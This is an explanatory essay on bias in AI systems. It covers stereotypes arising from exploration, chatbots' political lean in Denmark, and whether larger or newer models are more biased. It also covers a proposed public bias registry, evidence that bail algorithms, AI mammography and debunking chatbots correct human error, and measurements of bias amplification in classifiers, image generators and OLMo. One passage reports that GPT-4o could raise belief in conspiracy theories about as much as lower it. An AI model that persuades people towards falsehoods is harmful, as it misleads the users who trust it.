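She always hires from the group with the higher estimate, and tosses a coin when the estimates are equal. Say the coin picks a Green, who succeeds. The estimate for Greens rises to 67% while the estimate for Blues stays at 50%, so she hires another Green next. After she has hired ten Greens, eight of whom succeeded, the estimate is 75% for Greens and still 50% for Blues.

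The employer has never seen a Blue work, and her rule gives her no reason to try one. With these numbers, about two employers in three would never hire anyone from the group that lost the first toss. All her records are accurate, and every choice looks sensible at the time. She could discover her mistake only by exploring, that is, by sometimes hiring from the group that currently looks worse. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2021) studied this process in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration* before Wu's team applied the idea to language models. A model can repeat this pattern without any change to its weights, as long as its prompt contains the earlier results.

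Interactions between models can also produce bias. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of model-based agents interact until they settled on shared conventions. Strong collective biases could emerge even when the agents showed none individually, so testing a single agent would have missed them.

A model's bias can also fall between inherited and invented. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) reports that ChatGPT-4o and a Qwen model followed the crowd even when the behaviour described in the prompt clearly did not reflect people's preferences. The researchers suggest that models may imitate behaviour that their training text correctly describes as biased. Models could then learn to make human errors from scientific papers about those errors, and deleting prejudiced text would not solve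 this problem.

### The political lean of chatbots

Many political questions have no factually correct answer, so measuring a political lean again raises the question of which baseline to use. In February and March 2026, researchers tested how models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots responded to statements from questionnaires for candidates in Danish elections, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*. All the models came out at the centre or to the left of it, near parties such as the Social Democrats and The Alternative.

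The baseline is the range of Danish parties, so the result does not show that the models stand to the left of the average Danish voter or of their training text. It also cannot show whether they exaggerate a lean they inherited. A model with the same political positions might look rather different when compared with another country's parties, although the researchers say that colleagues in Germany, Norway and the Netherlands have found a similar pattern.

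The team also created fictional voters based on real candidates' answers and asked chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often, while some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. Liberal Alliance is a free-market party, so the pattern is not simply a lean to the left. These skewed recommendations could matter more to a voter than the chatbot's own position, because a voter who agrees with Venstre might never get it as the top recommendation.

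Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, used a baseline that does not depend on anyone's politics. They inserted the names of 984 politicians into sentences that already determined the answer, such as one saying that financial disclosures had revealed a politician's undisclosed business ties. The name should not affect whether a model calls this a conflict of interest. But across 16 models with public weights, politicians from the centre to the left scored 0.040 on average and those on the right scored −0.052. Each score is relative to the average politician, so the gap shows unequal treatment but not whether the models are too favourable to one side or too unfavourable to the other.

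### Whether newer models are worse

Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues and Hofmann and colleagues among their evidence that biases grow with each generation, but both studies mainly compare models of different sizes. The two comparisons are easy to confuse because newer models have often been larger. Bai and colleagues found stronger associations in larger models, but the models' decisions did not become more biased with size. In Hofmann and colleagues, larger models showed more prejudice about dialect but less when the prompt named the group. Of the studies described so far, only Wu and colleagues directly support the claim that newer models are worse.

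The audit by Elbouanani and colleagues gives this view mixed support. The average size of the bias was 0.105 in larger models and 0.076 in smaller ones, and slightly higher in newer Qwen models than in older ones of the same size. Training models to follow instructions reduced the bias but didn't change which groups came out ahead. However, for each sentence, the researchers divided a name's effect by the spread across all names, so a model whose predictions vary between 98% and 99% can score as high as one whose predictions vary between 50% and 90%, if the same names always come out on top. The higher scores of larger models may therefore reflect more consistent bias rather than a larger effect on their answers.

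Studies of errors in judgement suggest the opposite. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models and found answers consistent with a cognitive bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Larger model size reduced this by up to 39.5%. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured omission bias with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a friend could put an injured deer out of its misery. One question asks whether to tell the friend to do it, and the other asks whether to stop a friend who is about to do it. Answering "no" to both means preferring inaction regardless of what happens to the deer.

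The smaller Llama model answered "no" to both questions in 49% of the pairs, and the larger one did so in 11%. The smaller and larger Gemma models did so in 55% and 30%, and the Qwen models in 27% and 17%. Random answers would give a double "no" in 25% of the pairs and a double "yes" in another 25%, but the smaller Llama model gave a double "yes" in only 5%, so its lean towards inaction was systematic. Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned the other way, with 6% double "no" and 23% double "yes". The researchers had picked scenarios that were likely to provoke disagreement, and these produced far more omission bias than the ones they left out. The study also had no human participants, so it cannot show whether the larger models had become less biased than people.

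| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Larger and smaller models | Stronger stereotyped associations with size, no trend in decisions |
| Hofmann and colleagues | Larger and smaller models | More prejudice about dialect, less about the named group |
| Wu and colleagues | Newer and larger models with others | Less fair treatment of invented groups |
| Elbouanani and colleagues | Size, version and instruction training | More bias with size, slightly more in newer Qwen models, less after instruction training |
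| *The Bias is in the Details* | Larger and smaller models | Fewer cognitive biases |
| Lee and colleagues | Larger and smaller models of one family | Less omission bias |
| Huang | Ten models of different ages and sizes | No consistent order |

One plausible reading is that larger models learn the associations in their training text more thoroughly, including prejudices, while also getting better at giving the same answer to equivalent questions. If so, "bias" as a whole has no single trend. The evidence is also old for this field. Huang tested the most recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, but on moral dilemmas, not stereotypes. The tests of racial and gender stereotypes above mostly concern GPT-4, GPT-4o and models about as old or older. They don't show whether the chatbots of late 2026 are more prejudiced than those models, so they don't establish that every generation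 is worse than the last.

### A public registry of model biases

Marin-Llobet and colleagues propose a registry that would settle such questions with regular measurements. Independent auditors would give each model the same indirect tests and keep dated versions of the tests so that results stay comparable over time. The registry would cover both hidden and open biases, including less familiar ones such as judging character from faces, in areas from college admissions to medical diagnosis.

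They want the results to have legal consequences. Regulators could set a limit on bias and tighten it gradually, as the US Department of Energy does with refrigerators' energy use, and keep badly biased models out of high-stakes work. Developers might pay a tax that rises with a model's bias and sales, and share liability with the companies that use the model. One of the three, Lehr, owns equity in Cangrade, a company that works on removing bias from machine-learning models. They state that Cangrade did not fund the commentary and does not expect to profit from it.

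Marin-Llobet and colleagues' requests for access are the most clearly useful part of their proposal. They ask developers to give auditors snapshots of models from successive stages of training, keep old models available and disclose where their data came from. The Llama comparison by Cheung and colleagues shows how much auditors can learn from a snapshot taken before chatbot training, and claims about successive generations of models are hard to check once a company has withdrawn the earlier ones. A registry would also need human participants to answer the same questions. Otherwise, it could record that models are biased without showing whether they are more biased than the people they might replace.

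A tax or a ban would need much more reliable scores than a public record does. In Huang, a conventional test that reverses the question would rank Sonnet 4.5 as the worst model and GPT-5.6-Luna as one of the best. A test with neutral labels would reverse that order, so the choice of test could determine which company was taxed or banned.

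## The view that AI tools correct more error than they spread

People who hold the corrective view can accept that AI tools are biased, and even that some are more biased than the people they learned from. They compare the tools with what the user would otherwise have relied on, such as memory, a web search, a friend, or a biased official. A chatbot that gets one medical question in ten wrong is worse than a good pharmacist but may be much better than a friend's guess.

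Suppose the chatbot errs on 10% of these questions, friends on 30% and pharmacists on 4%. The chatbot then prevents 20 errors for every 100 questions people would otherwise have asked friends, and adds 6 for every 100 they would have asked pharmacists. It reduces errors overall if more than about 23% of the questions would otherwise have gone to friends and the rest to pharmacists. The chatbot could therefore leave some users worse informed and still do more good than harm, because its overall effect depends on the sources it replaces as well as its own error rate.

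In politics, AI tools are usually compared with social media. Roper (2026) quotes the philosopher Dan Williams in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, who argues that social media moved influence from experts to the public and that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion". In a 2026 analysis for the Financial Times, John Burn-Murdoch used tens of thousands of survey responses to test how popular chatbots steer conversations about politics. All of them nudged people away from extreme positions and towards moderate ones closer to expert opinion, although Grok steered towards the centre-right. This supports Williams's description, but moving towards the centre makes a belief more accurate only if the evidence supports the moderate position.

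### How a model can do better than the people it learned from

If people make different mistakes, combining their answers removes much of the error. Suppose five people estimate the length of a 100-metre bridge. In the first row of the table, their errors are random. In the second, everyone also overestimates by 10 metres, perhaps because the bridge looks longer from where they are standing.

| Errors | Estimates (metres) | Average | Error of the average |
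|---|---|---|---|
| Random only | 82, 94, 100, 106, 118 | 100 | 0 |
| Random plus a shared bias | 92, 104, 110, 116, 128 | 110 | 10 |

Random errors rarely cancel as neatly as they do here, but they shrink as the group grows. If the errors are independent, then on average:

squared error of the average = bias² + (standard deviation)² / number of people

The standard deviation of these estimates is 12 metres. With a shared bias of 10 metres, the typical error (the root mean squared error) is 15.6 metres for one person and 10.1 metres for the average of 100 people. Averaging the estimates of a million people would not bring it below 10 metres.

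Choosing the most probable answer works somewhat like a vote, although a language model does not literally average its training text. If 55% of writers name Canberra as the capital of Australia and the rest name Sydney or Melbourne, a model that always picks the most probable answer will be right every time. If most writers named Sydney, the model would repeat their mistake. Learning from many people therefore protects a model against individual mistakes but not against shared biases.

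To correct a shared bias, developers can train a model on outcomes instead of opinions. A program for reading mammograms can learn from whether a biopsy found cancer, so it does not have to copy radiologists' mistakes. This works only if the outcome measures what the model is meant to predict. The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was trained on the cost of patients' care instead of how ill they were.

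### Judges and bail

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often has to decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends largely on a prediction of whether the defendant would miss court or commit a crime if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City court records to make this prediction (*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, 2017).

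Comparing the algorithm with the judges was difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge may also have jailed someone for a good reason that the records omit, such as their behaviour in the courtroom. The researchers therefore relied on differences in leniency between judges who see similar cases. They had the algorithm pick the riskiest of the defendants whom lenient judges had released, until the share jailed matched that of a stricter judge. These defendants' outcomes were known, so the researchers could compare the algorithm's choices with those of the stricter judges.

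In the simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to about a quarter while jailing the same number of people, or cut the jail population by about 40% without any increase in crime. It could also reduce the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail at the same time. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, which New York judges were supposed to consider. The results were similar in a national dataset.

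The team also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, and concluded that judges respond to "noise" as if it were useful information. A consistent rule removes this kind of error. Mullainathan, who worked on the bail study, and a co-author note that the same judge treats cases differently from day to day, whereas an algorithm always gives defendants with identical records the same score.

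Behavioral Scientist's *How Algorithms Can Fight Bias Instead of Entrench It* warns that recorded outcomes can be biased too. If Black people who reoffend are more likely to be convicted, an algorithm will learn to overestimate their risk. This problem is probably smaller for the study's main outcome, missed court dates, which depend less on the police than new arrests do. A bigger limitation is that the gains come from a simulation in which the algorithm decides alone, while real judges who receive risk scores often override them.

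### Radiologists and breast cancer

The evidence from breast screening is stronger in this respect, because it comes from a randomised trial in ordinary clinics. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 100,000 women in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI tool scored each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. A single radiologist then read each mammogram, except those with the highest scores, which two radiologists read.

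Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. It also reduced the radiologists' reading work and caused no more false alarms, since both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates of interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

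These figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra 1.4 cancers found per 1,000, not from the drop of 0.2 in interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared after the period the trial could record, and finding those early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm. Even so, the trial provides the comparison needed to test the corrective view, between a clinic with the tool and the same kind of clinic without it.

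### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The bail algorithm and the mammography tool each make one narrow prediction that people can check later, whereas a chatbot answers questions about almost anything. It can improve a user's knowledge only if the user believes it. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people who believe conspiracy theories, who are supposed to be especially hard to persuade.

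In one study, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then received their reasons and rating, with instructions to persuade them that the theory was wrong. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

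In the original analysis, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. After the first experiment, 27.4% of those who had discussed their theory rated it below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Their belief had not rebounded 10 days or two months later. Belief fell by 5.8 points even among people who rated the theory as most important to their worldview. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

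In June 2026, the journal Science published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explains that the paper's team had applied its screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The average reduction is still about 20% of the initial belief and still lasted two months. Political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

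Later studies mostly found smaller effects. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people talked to GPT-4o for two rounds. Belief fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and by 5 points for other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscience. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team, found that belief in conspiracy theories about COVID-19 fell by 7.9 points relative to a control group. Among believers, 12% became sceptics after talking to the chatbot, compared with fewer than 1% in the control group.

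The effect does not seem to depend much on the persuader being a machine. When Boissin and colleagues told some participants that they were talking to an expert, the effect was about the same. In Ballot and colleagues' study, it was nearly twice as large when participants thought they were talking to a person. A well-informed friend might therefore do at least as well with the same facts, but few people have a friend who can answer detailed claims about both the Kennedy assassination and vaccines.

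A conversation about an unrelated topic is a weak baseline for judging a chatbot, because it differs from what people might otherwise have heard. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, also compared the chatbot with a simple statement that the participant's theory was incorrect. Among 1,802 Republicans who believed in fraud in the 2020 election, the conversations reduced confidence in the theory more than the statement did. The statement is closer to a short fact-check, but the comparison still leaves out search engines, which most people would turn to.

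### Chatbots compared with web search

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared chatbots with internet search in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They first surveyed 2,499 people after the 2024 general election and estimated that as many as 13% of eligible UK voters had used a chatbot to look up political information before it. They then ran randomised trials with 2,858 other people.

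In the main trial, 1,147 participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person researched two of these topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and then rated the statements again. Ratings on the other two topics showed how much people's answers would change without research.

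Chatbot users and people using search both came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, by nearly the same amount. The changes were small, at most about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average, and search users took about 20. In another trial, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to support whatever the user already believed, or to argue for a randomly chosen side, and found no difference from the ordinary version.

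The study's title describes chatbots as "as effective" as search, which is a little stronger than the data allow. On the statistical model's scale, doing research improved knowledge by 0.26, and the estimated advantage of chatbots over search was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. That range extends beyond the differences the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible, which were those within 0.05 of zero. Chatbots could therefore have improved knowledge by about a third less than search did, or by 50% more.

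A tie between chatbots and search only partly supports the corrective view. It counts against the fear that people who switch from search to chatbots will believe more falsehoods about politics. The switch saves them time, but the tie gives no sign that they will know more. The chatbots were also older models that mostly lacked web access, and many search engines now put an AI summary above their results, so the two are now harder to separate.

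### Whether biased software is easier to repair

Sendhil Mullainathan helped run both the experiment with CVs and the study of hospital software described earlier. *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), his article for The New York Times, compares the two. The experiment used thousands of invented CVs but did not show which firms were at fault. It also did not lead to a remedy, since training people to overcome implicit bias has, at best, a modest effect. After the hospital software study, the team offered health systems free help building less biased versions, and many accepted.

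Software is easier to test than a person because an investigator can enter the same patient twice, change one detail and compare the scores. A hiring manager would notice the second CV and might not know why they had rejected the first. Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan add that people who build an algorithm have to specify what it should predict, which makes trade-offs between competing values visible. They think algorithms can become "a positive force for equity", but only with the right safeguards.

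In *Keeping Algorithms Fair*, published in Communications of the ACM, Mullainathan also says that a biased algorithm should make us worry even more about human decisions. If the software learned its bias from the decisions of doctors or employers, removing the software would leave the same people making the same decisions, with less evidence of their bias.

The main objection is that outsiders rarely get the access that Obermeyer and colleagues had. A company that sells software to courts or employers may refuse to share its code or data, leaving the people affected by the software with little more information than a job applicant rejected by a person has.

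Chatbots are an intermediate case. Anyone can ask one the same question a thousand times with small changes, as Huang did with moral dilemmas, which no human adviser would tolerate. But an outsider who finds a bias may not learn its cause, and only the developer can retrain a commercial chatbot. Fixing the bias may also take more than changing what the model is trained to predict, which worked for the hospital software. Mullainathan's argument therefore works best for software with a narrow task, records of outcomes, and an owner willing to change it.

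### What the view needs to be true of chatbots

Defenders of the corrective view need two premises to extend it from narrow tools to chatbots. The first is that chatbots' answers are mostly right, and right more often than whatever they replace. The fact-check of the conspiracy conversations is encouraging, but those conversations were about popular theories that people had already debunked many times in the model's training text.

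The second premise is that truth persuades better than falsehood. Otherwise, whoever instructs a chatbot could use its persuasiveness to mislead people, and its effect on their knowledge would depend on those instructions. This premise is in some doubt because *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o could raise belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it could lower it.

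## Whether training exaggerates the bias in the data

If an AI tool only mirrors its training data, its output should be about as skewed as the data, whereas a tool that amplifies bias should produce more skewed output. Researchers with access to both the data and the model have often found that the output was more skewed. Some of that exaggeration is real and follows from simple arithmetic, but much of it disappeared when researchers compared like with like.

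### Why the most accurate guess can be the most skewed

Two hypothetical programs label the cook in kitchen pictures as a woman or a man. The cook is a woman in 66 of every 100 pictures, but the pictures are too blurred to show which ones. The first program always chooses the likelier answer, so it labels all 100 cooks as women. The second answers at random, in proportion to the data, so it labels about 66 as women. The first program is right more often, 66% of the time compared with 55% (0.66 × 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.34), but it exaggerates the share of women by 34 percentage points, while the second adds nothing to the skew in the data.

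To see when exaggeration pays, let q be the share of women among pictures that look alike to the program, and r the probability that it says "woman". Then:

accuracy = r × q + (1 − r) × (1 − q) = (1 − q) + r × (2q − 1)

If q is above one half, 2q − 1 is positive and every increase in r improves accuracy. Accuracy is therefore highest at r = 1, when the program always names the majority, whether that is 51% or 99% of cases. Developers who reward a program only for correct answers therefore also reward it for exaggerating whenever it cannot tell the cases apart. Glickman and Sharot saw this kind of exaggeration when they trained a classifier on their participants' judgements of faces, and a bias of 3 points grew to 15 points.

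Most pictures contain some clues, such as hair or clothing. The odds of a woman start at 66 to 34, or 1.94 to 1, so the program should say "man" only when it sees clues more than 1.94 times as common in pictures of men. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out what follows when the clues form a bell curve for each group, with the same width but a different centre. If p is the majority's share and D is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations, the most accurate program exaggerates the majority's share by:

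exaggeration = 1 − p − (1 − p) × Φ(b + D/2) − p × Φ(b − D/2), where b = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / D

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table applies the formula to the kitchen pictures.

| Distance between the groups (D) | Pictures labelled "woman" | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no clues) | 100% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 67% |
| 1 | 77% | 73% |
| 2 | 69% | 85% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% |

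The exaggeration shrinks quickly as the clues improve, and a program that is always right cannot exaggerate at all. Results on real data can be close to what the formula gives. In a set of diabetes records where the larger group also made up 66% and D was 1.15, the formula gives an exaggeration of about 9 points, and Leino's team measured 8.

The result depends on the bell curves. If the only clue is an accessory that points to the right gender 80% of the time, the best program follows it. The program then labels 60% of the pictures "woman", which understates the true share.

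Training can also exaggerate a bias without improving accuracy. Leino and colleagues showed that, with too few examples, a standard training method gives too much weight to weak clues. If most of these clues point towards one group, together they make the program predict that group too often, even when the groups are equally common. In simulations, this bias grew with the number of weak clues and shrank with more training examples. When the researchers removed such clues from a network that judged whether celebrities' faces were "attractive", 95% of the bias in its predictions disappeared.

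A language model can pick words at random according to their probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely one, and a setting called temperature controls how closely it follows those probabilities. At temperature T, the model raises the odds between two words to the power 1/T. If the odds of "she" over "he" are 66 to 34, the model writes "she" 66% of the time at a temperature of 1, 72% at 0.7 and 96% at 0.2. A developer can therefore make the output more skewed than the data by lowering the temperature, without changing what the model has learned. A later model that trains on this output will start from the higher figure.

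### Early measurements in image recognition

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied programs that name both what is in a photograph and the gender of the person in it. For each activity or object, they calculated each gender's share:

share of men = pictures with a man / (pictures with a man + pictures with a woman)

They then took the gender with more than half of the training pictures and compared its share before and after training:

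amplification = its share in the program's predictions − its share in the training data

A program's bias amplification is the average increase in gender skew from the training data to the predictions, across all activities or objects. In one collection of photographs, women were 66% of the cooks in the training pictures and 84% in the predictions, an increase of 18 points. Most activities changed far less, and fewer than half showed any amplification. The average was 5 points in this collection and about 4 points in a second one, labelled with 66 kinds of object. In the second collection, men were 70% of the people pictured with keyboards in the data and 83% in the predictions, one of the larger increases.

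Zhao and colleagues adjusted the predictions for all the test pictures together so that gender shares stayed close to those in the training data. This reduced the average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### How much one threshold explained

Four years later, Wang and Russakovsky found three flaws in this measure. One is that it can give very different scores to equally biased programs, because it uses only the group with the larger share. For example, if 40 of 50 women and 10 of 50 men are painting, women make up 80% of the painters. A program that misses all 10 men who are painting raises that share to 100%, and the measure gives 20 points. A program that instead wrongly counts the 10 women who are not painting raises it only to 83%, and the measure gives 3 points, although both programs made 10 mistakes in favour of the same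 stereotype.

The measure also ignores how common each group is. Men make up about 71% of the people in the second collection but 56% of those pictured with ovens, so the data link ovens with women. The measure treats ovens as a male object because men are more than half of the people pictured with them. The program lowered men's share by another 10 points, which strengthened the link with women, but the measure counted the change as a reduction in bias.

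Finally, the measure does not show whether the person affected the program's prediction of the object or the object affected its prediction of the person. In pictures of men, the program detected keyboards in 0.20% of cases instead of 0.32%. In pictures of keyboards, it labelled 78% of the people as men when only 70% were. The keyboard was therefore leading the program to predict "man", and a developer would have needed to fix how the program labelled people, not how it detected keyboards.

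Wang and Russakovsky's replacement measure gives a separate number for each direction. They tested it by gradually hiding the people in the photographs. The old measure rose from 0.010 to 0.019, which would suggest that hiding people's gender made the program more biased by gender. On the new measure, the effect of gender on object labels fell from 0.001 to −0.005, while the effect of objects on gender labels rose from 0.027 to 0.049. With the person hidden, the program had to guess gender from the surroundings, much as with the blurred kitchen pictures.

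The program also labeled too many pictures "man", 75.6% when the correct share was 71.2%. It gave each picture a score and applied the label if the score passed a fixed threshold. Wang and Russakovsky moved the threshold until the program labeled about the correct share of pictures "man". Amplification on the original measure then fell from 0.040 to 0.001, whereas the more complicated remedy by Zhao's team had reduced it only to 0.021.

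One badly placed threshold therefore accounted for nearly all of the average exaggeration in a well-known result. Adjusting thresholds takes little effort, and developers of programs that sort people into groups should probably try it first. But the average can be near zero even when bias increased for some objects and fell for others. Adjusting the threshold also wouldn't help with the blurred kitchen pictures, which all get the same score, so the program would label either all of them "woman" or none. Where there are some clues, the adjustment usually lowers accuracy. At a distance of 1 in the table above, reducing the share of "woman" answers from 77% to 66% would lower accuracy by about 1 point.

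### When a shortcut is easier than the task

These studies used photographs that already contained a bias. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) introduced a bias themselves so that they could control its strength. They had programs sort small pictures into two classes according to what they showed, and inverted some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative. In one version, they inverted 20% of the pictures in one class and 80% in the other. Inversion has nothing to do with the object in a picture, but a program can easily detect it and use it to guess the class.

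The programs had no bias to exaggerate when inversion was unrelated to the class, and they consistently exaggerated the link when it was strong but imperfect. They did this most in early training, when they could already detect inversion but could not yet recognise the objects well. When the researchers swapped the two, so that the program had to detect inversion and the object was the possible shortcut, early training weakened the bias. In another experiment, the researchers blended two pictures, one showing the class and the other the group. The programs weakened the bias when the group was hard to see and exaggerated it when the group was much easier to see than the class.

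How much a program exaggerated the bias also depended on its capacity. Programs with very low capacity exaggerated it a lot, probably because they could learn little beyond the shortcut. Those with medium capacity exaggerated it less, and those with the highest capacity exaggerated it more again. Hall's team suspected that high-capacity programs use every available clue to become more confident, but found only a weak relation between overconfidence and exaggeration. The strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) that gave the best accuracy also differed from the strength that gave the least exaggeration, so developers may have to give up some accuracy to reduce exaggeration. Hall and colleagues tested only image programs with two classes and two groups, so their results suggest what to look for in a chatbot but cannot show that chatbots exaggerate bias in the same way.

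Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, use the term for something different, a gap in accuracy between groups. They compare one model trained on everybody with separate models for each group:

amplification = gap in error between groups with a shared model / gap with separate models

Suppose separate models for two groups have average errors of 10 and 12, while a shared model has errors of 9 and 15. The gap grows from 2 to 6, so the amplification, or the ratio of the two gaps, is 3. For simple linear models and a simplified neural network, the researchers derived formulas that predict this ratio from the data and the size of the model, and checked them in simulations. The ratio can be above 1 even when the groups are equally large and the data contain no misleading shortcut. Stopping training at the right time can reduce the ratio, but making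 the model larger does not always close the gap.

A program can match the gender shares in its data and still make more mistakes about women than about men, and the 2017 measure would not detect this.

### Image generators and their captions

Image generators sample at random, so they do not have to produce the more likely result every time. Early studies nevertheless reported that they strongly exaggerate bias. One of these, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi and colleagues, 2023), compared generated pictures with real-world statistics. As Seshadri and colleagues point out, this comparison does not show whether the generator exaggerated the bias in its training data.

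Seshadri's team compared pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the captioned web images it was trained on. For each of 62 occupations, they measured how far the share of women was from 50% in each set. On average, the generated pictures were 12.57 percentage points further from 50% than the training images, which looks like clear amplification.

However, the training captions were often unlike the prompts. More than half of the captions mentioned gender, and they did so more often when the person's gender was unusual for the job. For example, captions mentioned gender for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics, but only 30% of the pictures of male mechanics. A prompt such as "a photo of the face of a mechanic" resembles the captions without gender words, which accompany fewer pictures of women. Some words also differed in meaning. In captions, a "president" might run a company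 or a basketball team, whereas the generator mostly drew heads of state. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with captions and prompts that were more alike.

| Texts compared | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Prompts and all captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Prompts and captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Prompts and the most similar captions | 6.76 |
| Prompts and the most similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
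| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |

Applying both corrections to the captions removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. The last row slightly understates the amplification that remains, because many captions already specify the person's gender. For captions without gender words, the figure was 2.05. The remaining amplification also varied by prompt, from 1.1 points for "a photo of the face of" to 8.7 points for "a portrait photo of".

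The corrections explain the skew but do not remove it from the generated pictures. People do write short prompts without gender words, and the generator still shows them very few female engineers. It had learned fairly accurately what training pictures with plain captions look like, and those pictures were more skewed than the training data as a whole.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues avoided the problem in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) by using no captions or prompts. They trained generators on labelled photographs of celebrities and of clothes, then compared 10,000 generated pictures with real ones. The frequencies of features that are clearly present or absent changed by less than 1 percentage point on average. For features that come in degrees, the frequencies changed by 3.25 points for celebrities and 4.73 points for clothes.

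Part of the larger change may come from the software that labelled the pictures. If many noses fall just short of being labelled "pointy", a tiny difference in how the generator draws them will change many of the labels. The averages also ignore direction, so they include changes that made the output less skewed. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out guidance, a technique that reduces the variety of a generator's pictures. They suspect that it affects bias by favouring typical pictures, which would resemble the effect of a low temperature in a language model.

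The largest comparison supports the view that the data is an important source of bias. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label nearly 200 million people in a public collection of captioned web images. The collection itself was heavily skewed. For instance, people the software labelled as Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related words about three times as often as their share of the collection would predict.

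The researchers then tested thousands of words for social roles and traits. How often a word appeared with women or men in the data predicted 60–70% of the variation in gender bias in Stable Diffusion and in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. As with Caliskan's word vectors, we can infer little about the size of the bias from a good fit. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the remaining 30–40% to subtler effects of the data or to amplification, but their method cannot separate the two.

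### Language models with open training data

The same comparison is possible for a few language models. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, along with snapshots from different stages of training. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared the first OLMo model with its training text for 220 occupations. Only 28 appeared more often with female words than with male ones.

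In the training text, the average occupation was 25 percentage points away from an even split, or roughly 75–25. In passages by the base model, which had only gone through pre-training, it was 35 points away, or roughly 85–15. The exaggeration appeared even when the model sampled words at a temperature of 1, so a low temperature cannot fully explain it.

Some of the 10 points may come from the comparison itself. The researchers gave the model prompts such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", but in the training text they counted gendered words in all kinds of sentences that mentioned the occupation. The same problem inflated the first figure for Stable Diffusion. They also discarded the model's passages that used both male and female words, but kept such passages in the training text. The result is evidence that a language model can exaggerate a bias in its data, though the true exaggeration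 could be much smaller.

Later training changed the direction of the skew. After the model was trained on example answers, its average distance from an even split fell to 21 points. After preference training it was 25 points, but the model now wrote about women too often in most occupations. Looking for the reason in the preference data, Thaler and colleagues found that the preferred answers still favoured men, with an average imbalance of 12.8%, but the rejected answers favoured them more, at 20.4%. Preference training also pushes a model away from rejected answers, so it could shift the model further towards women than either set of answers.

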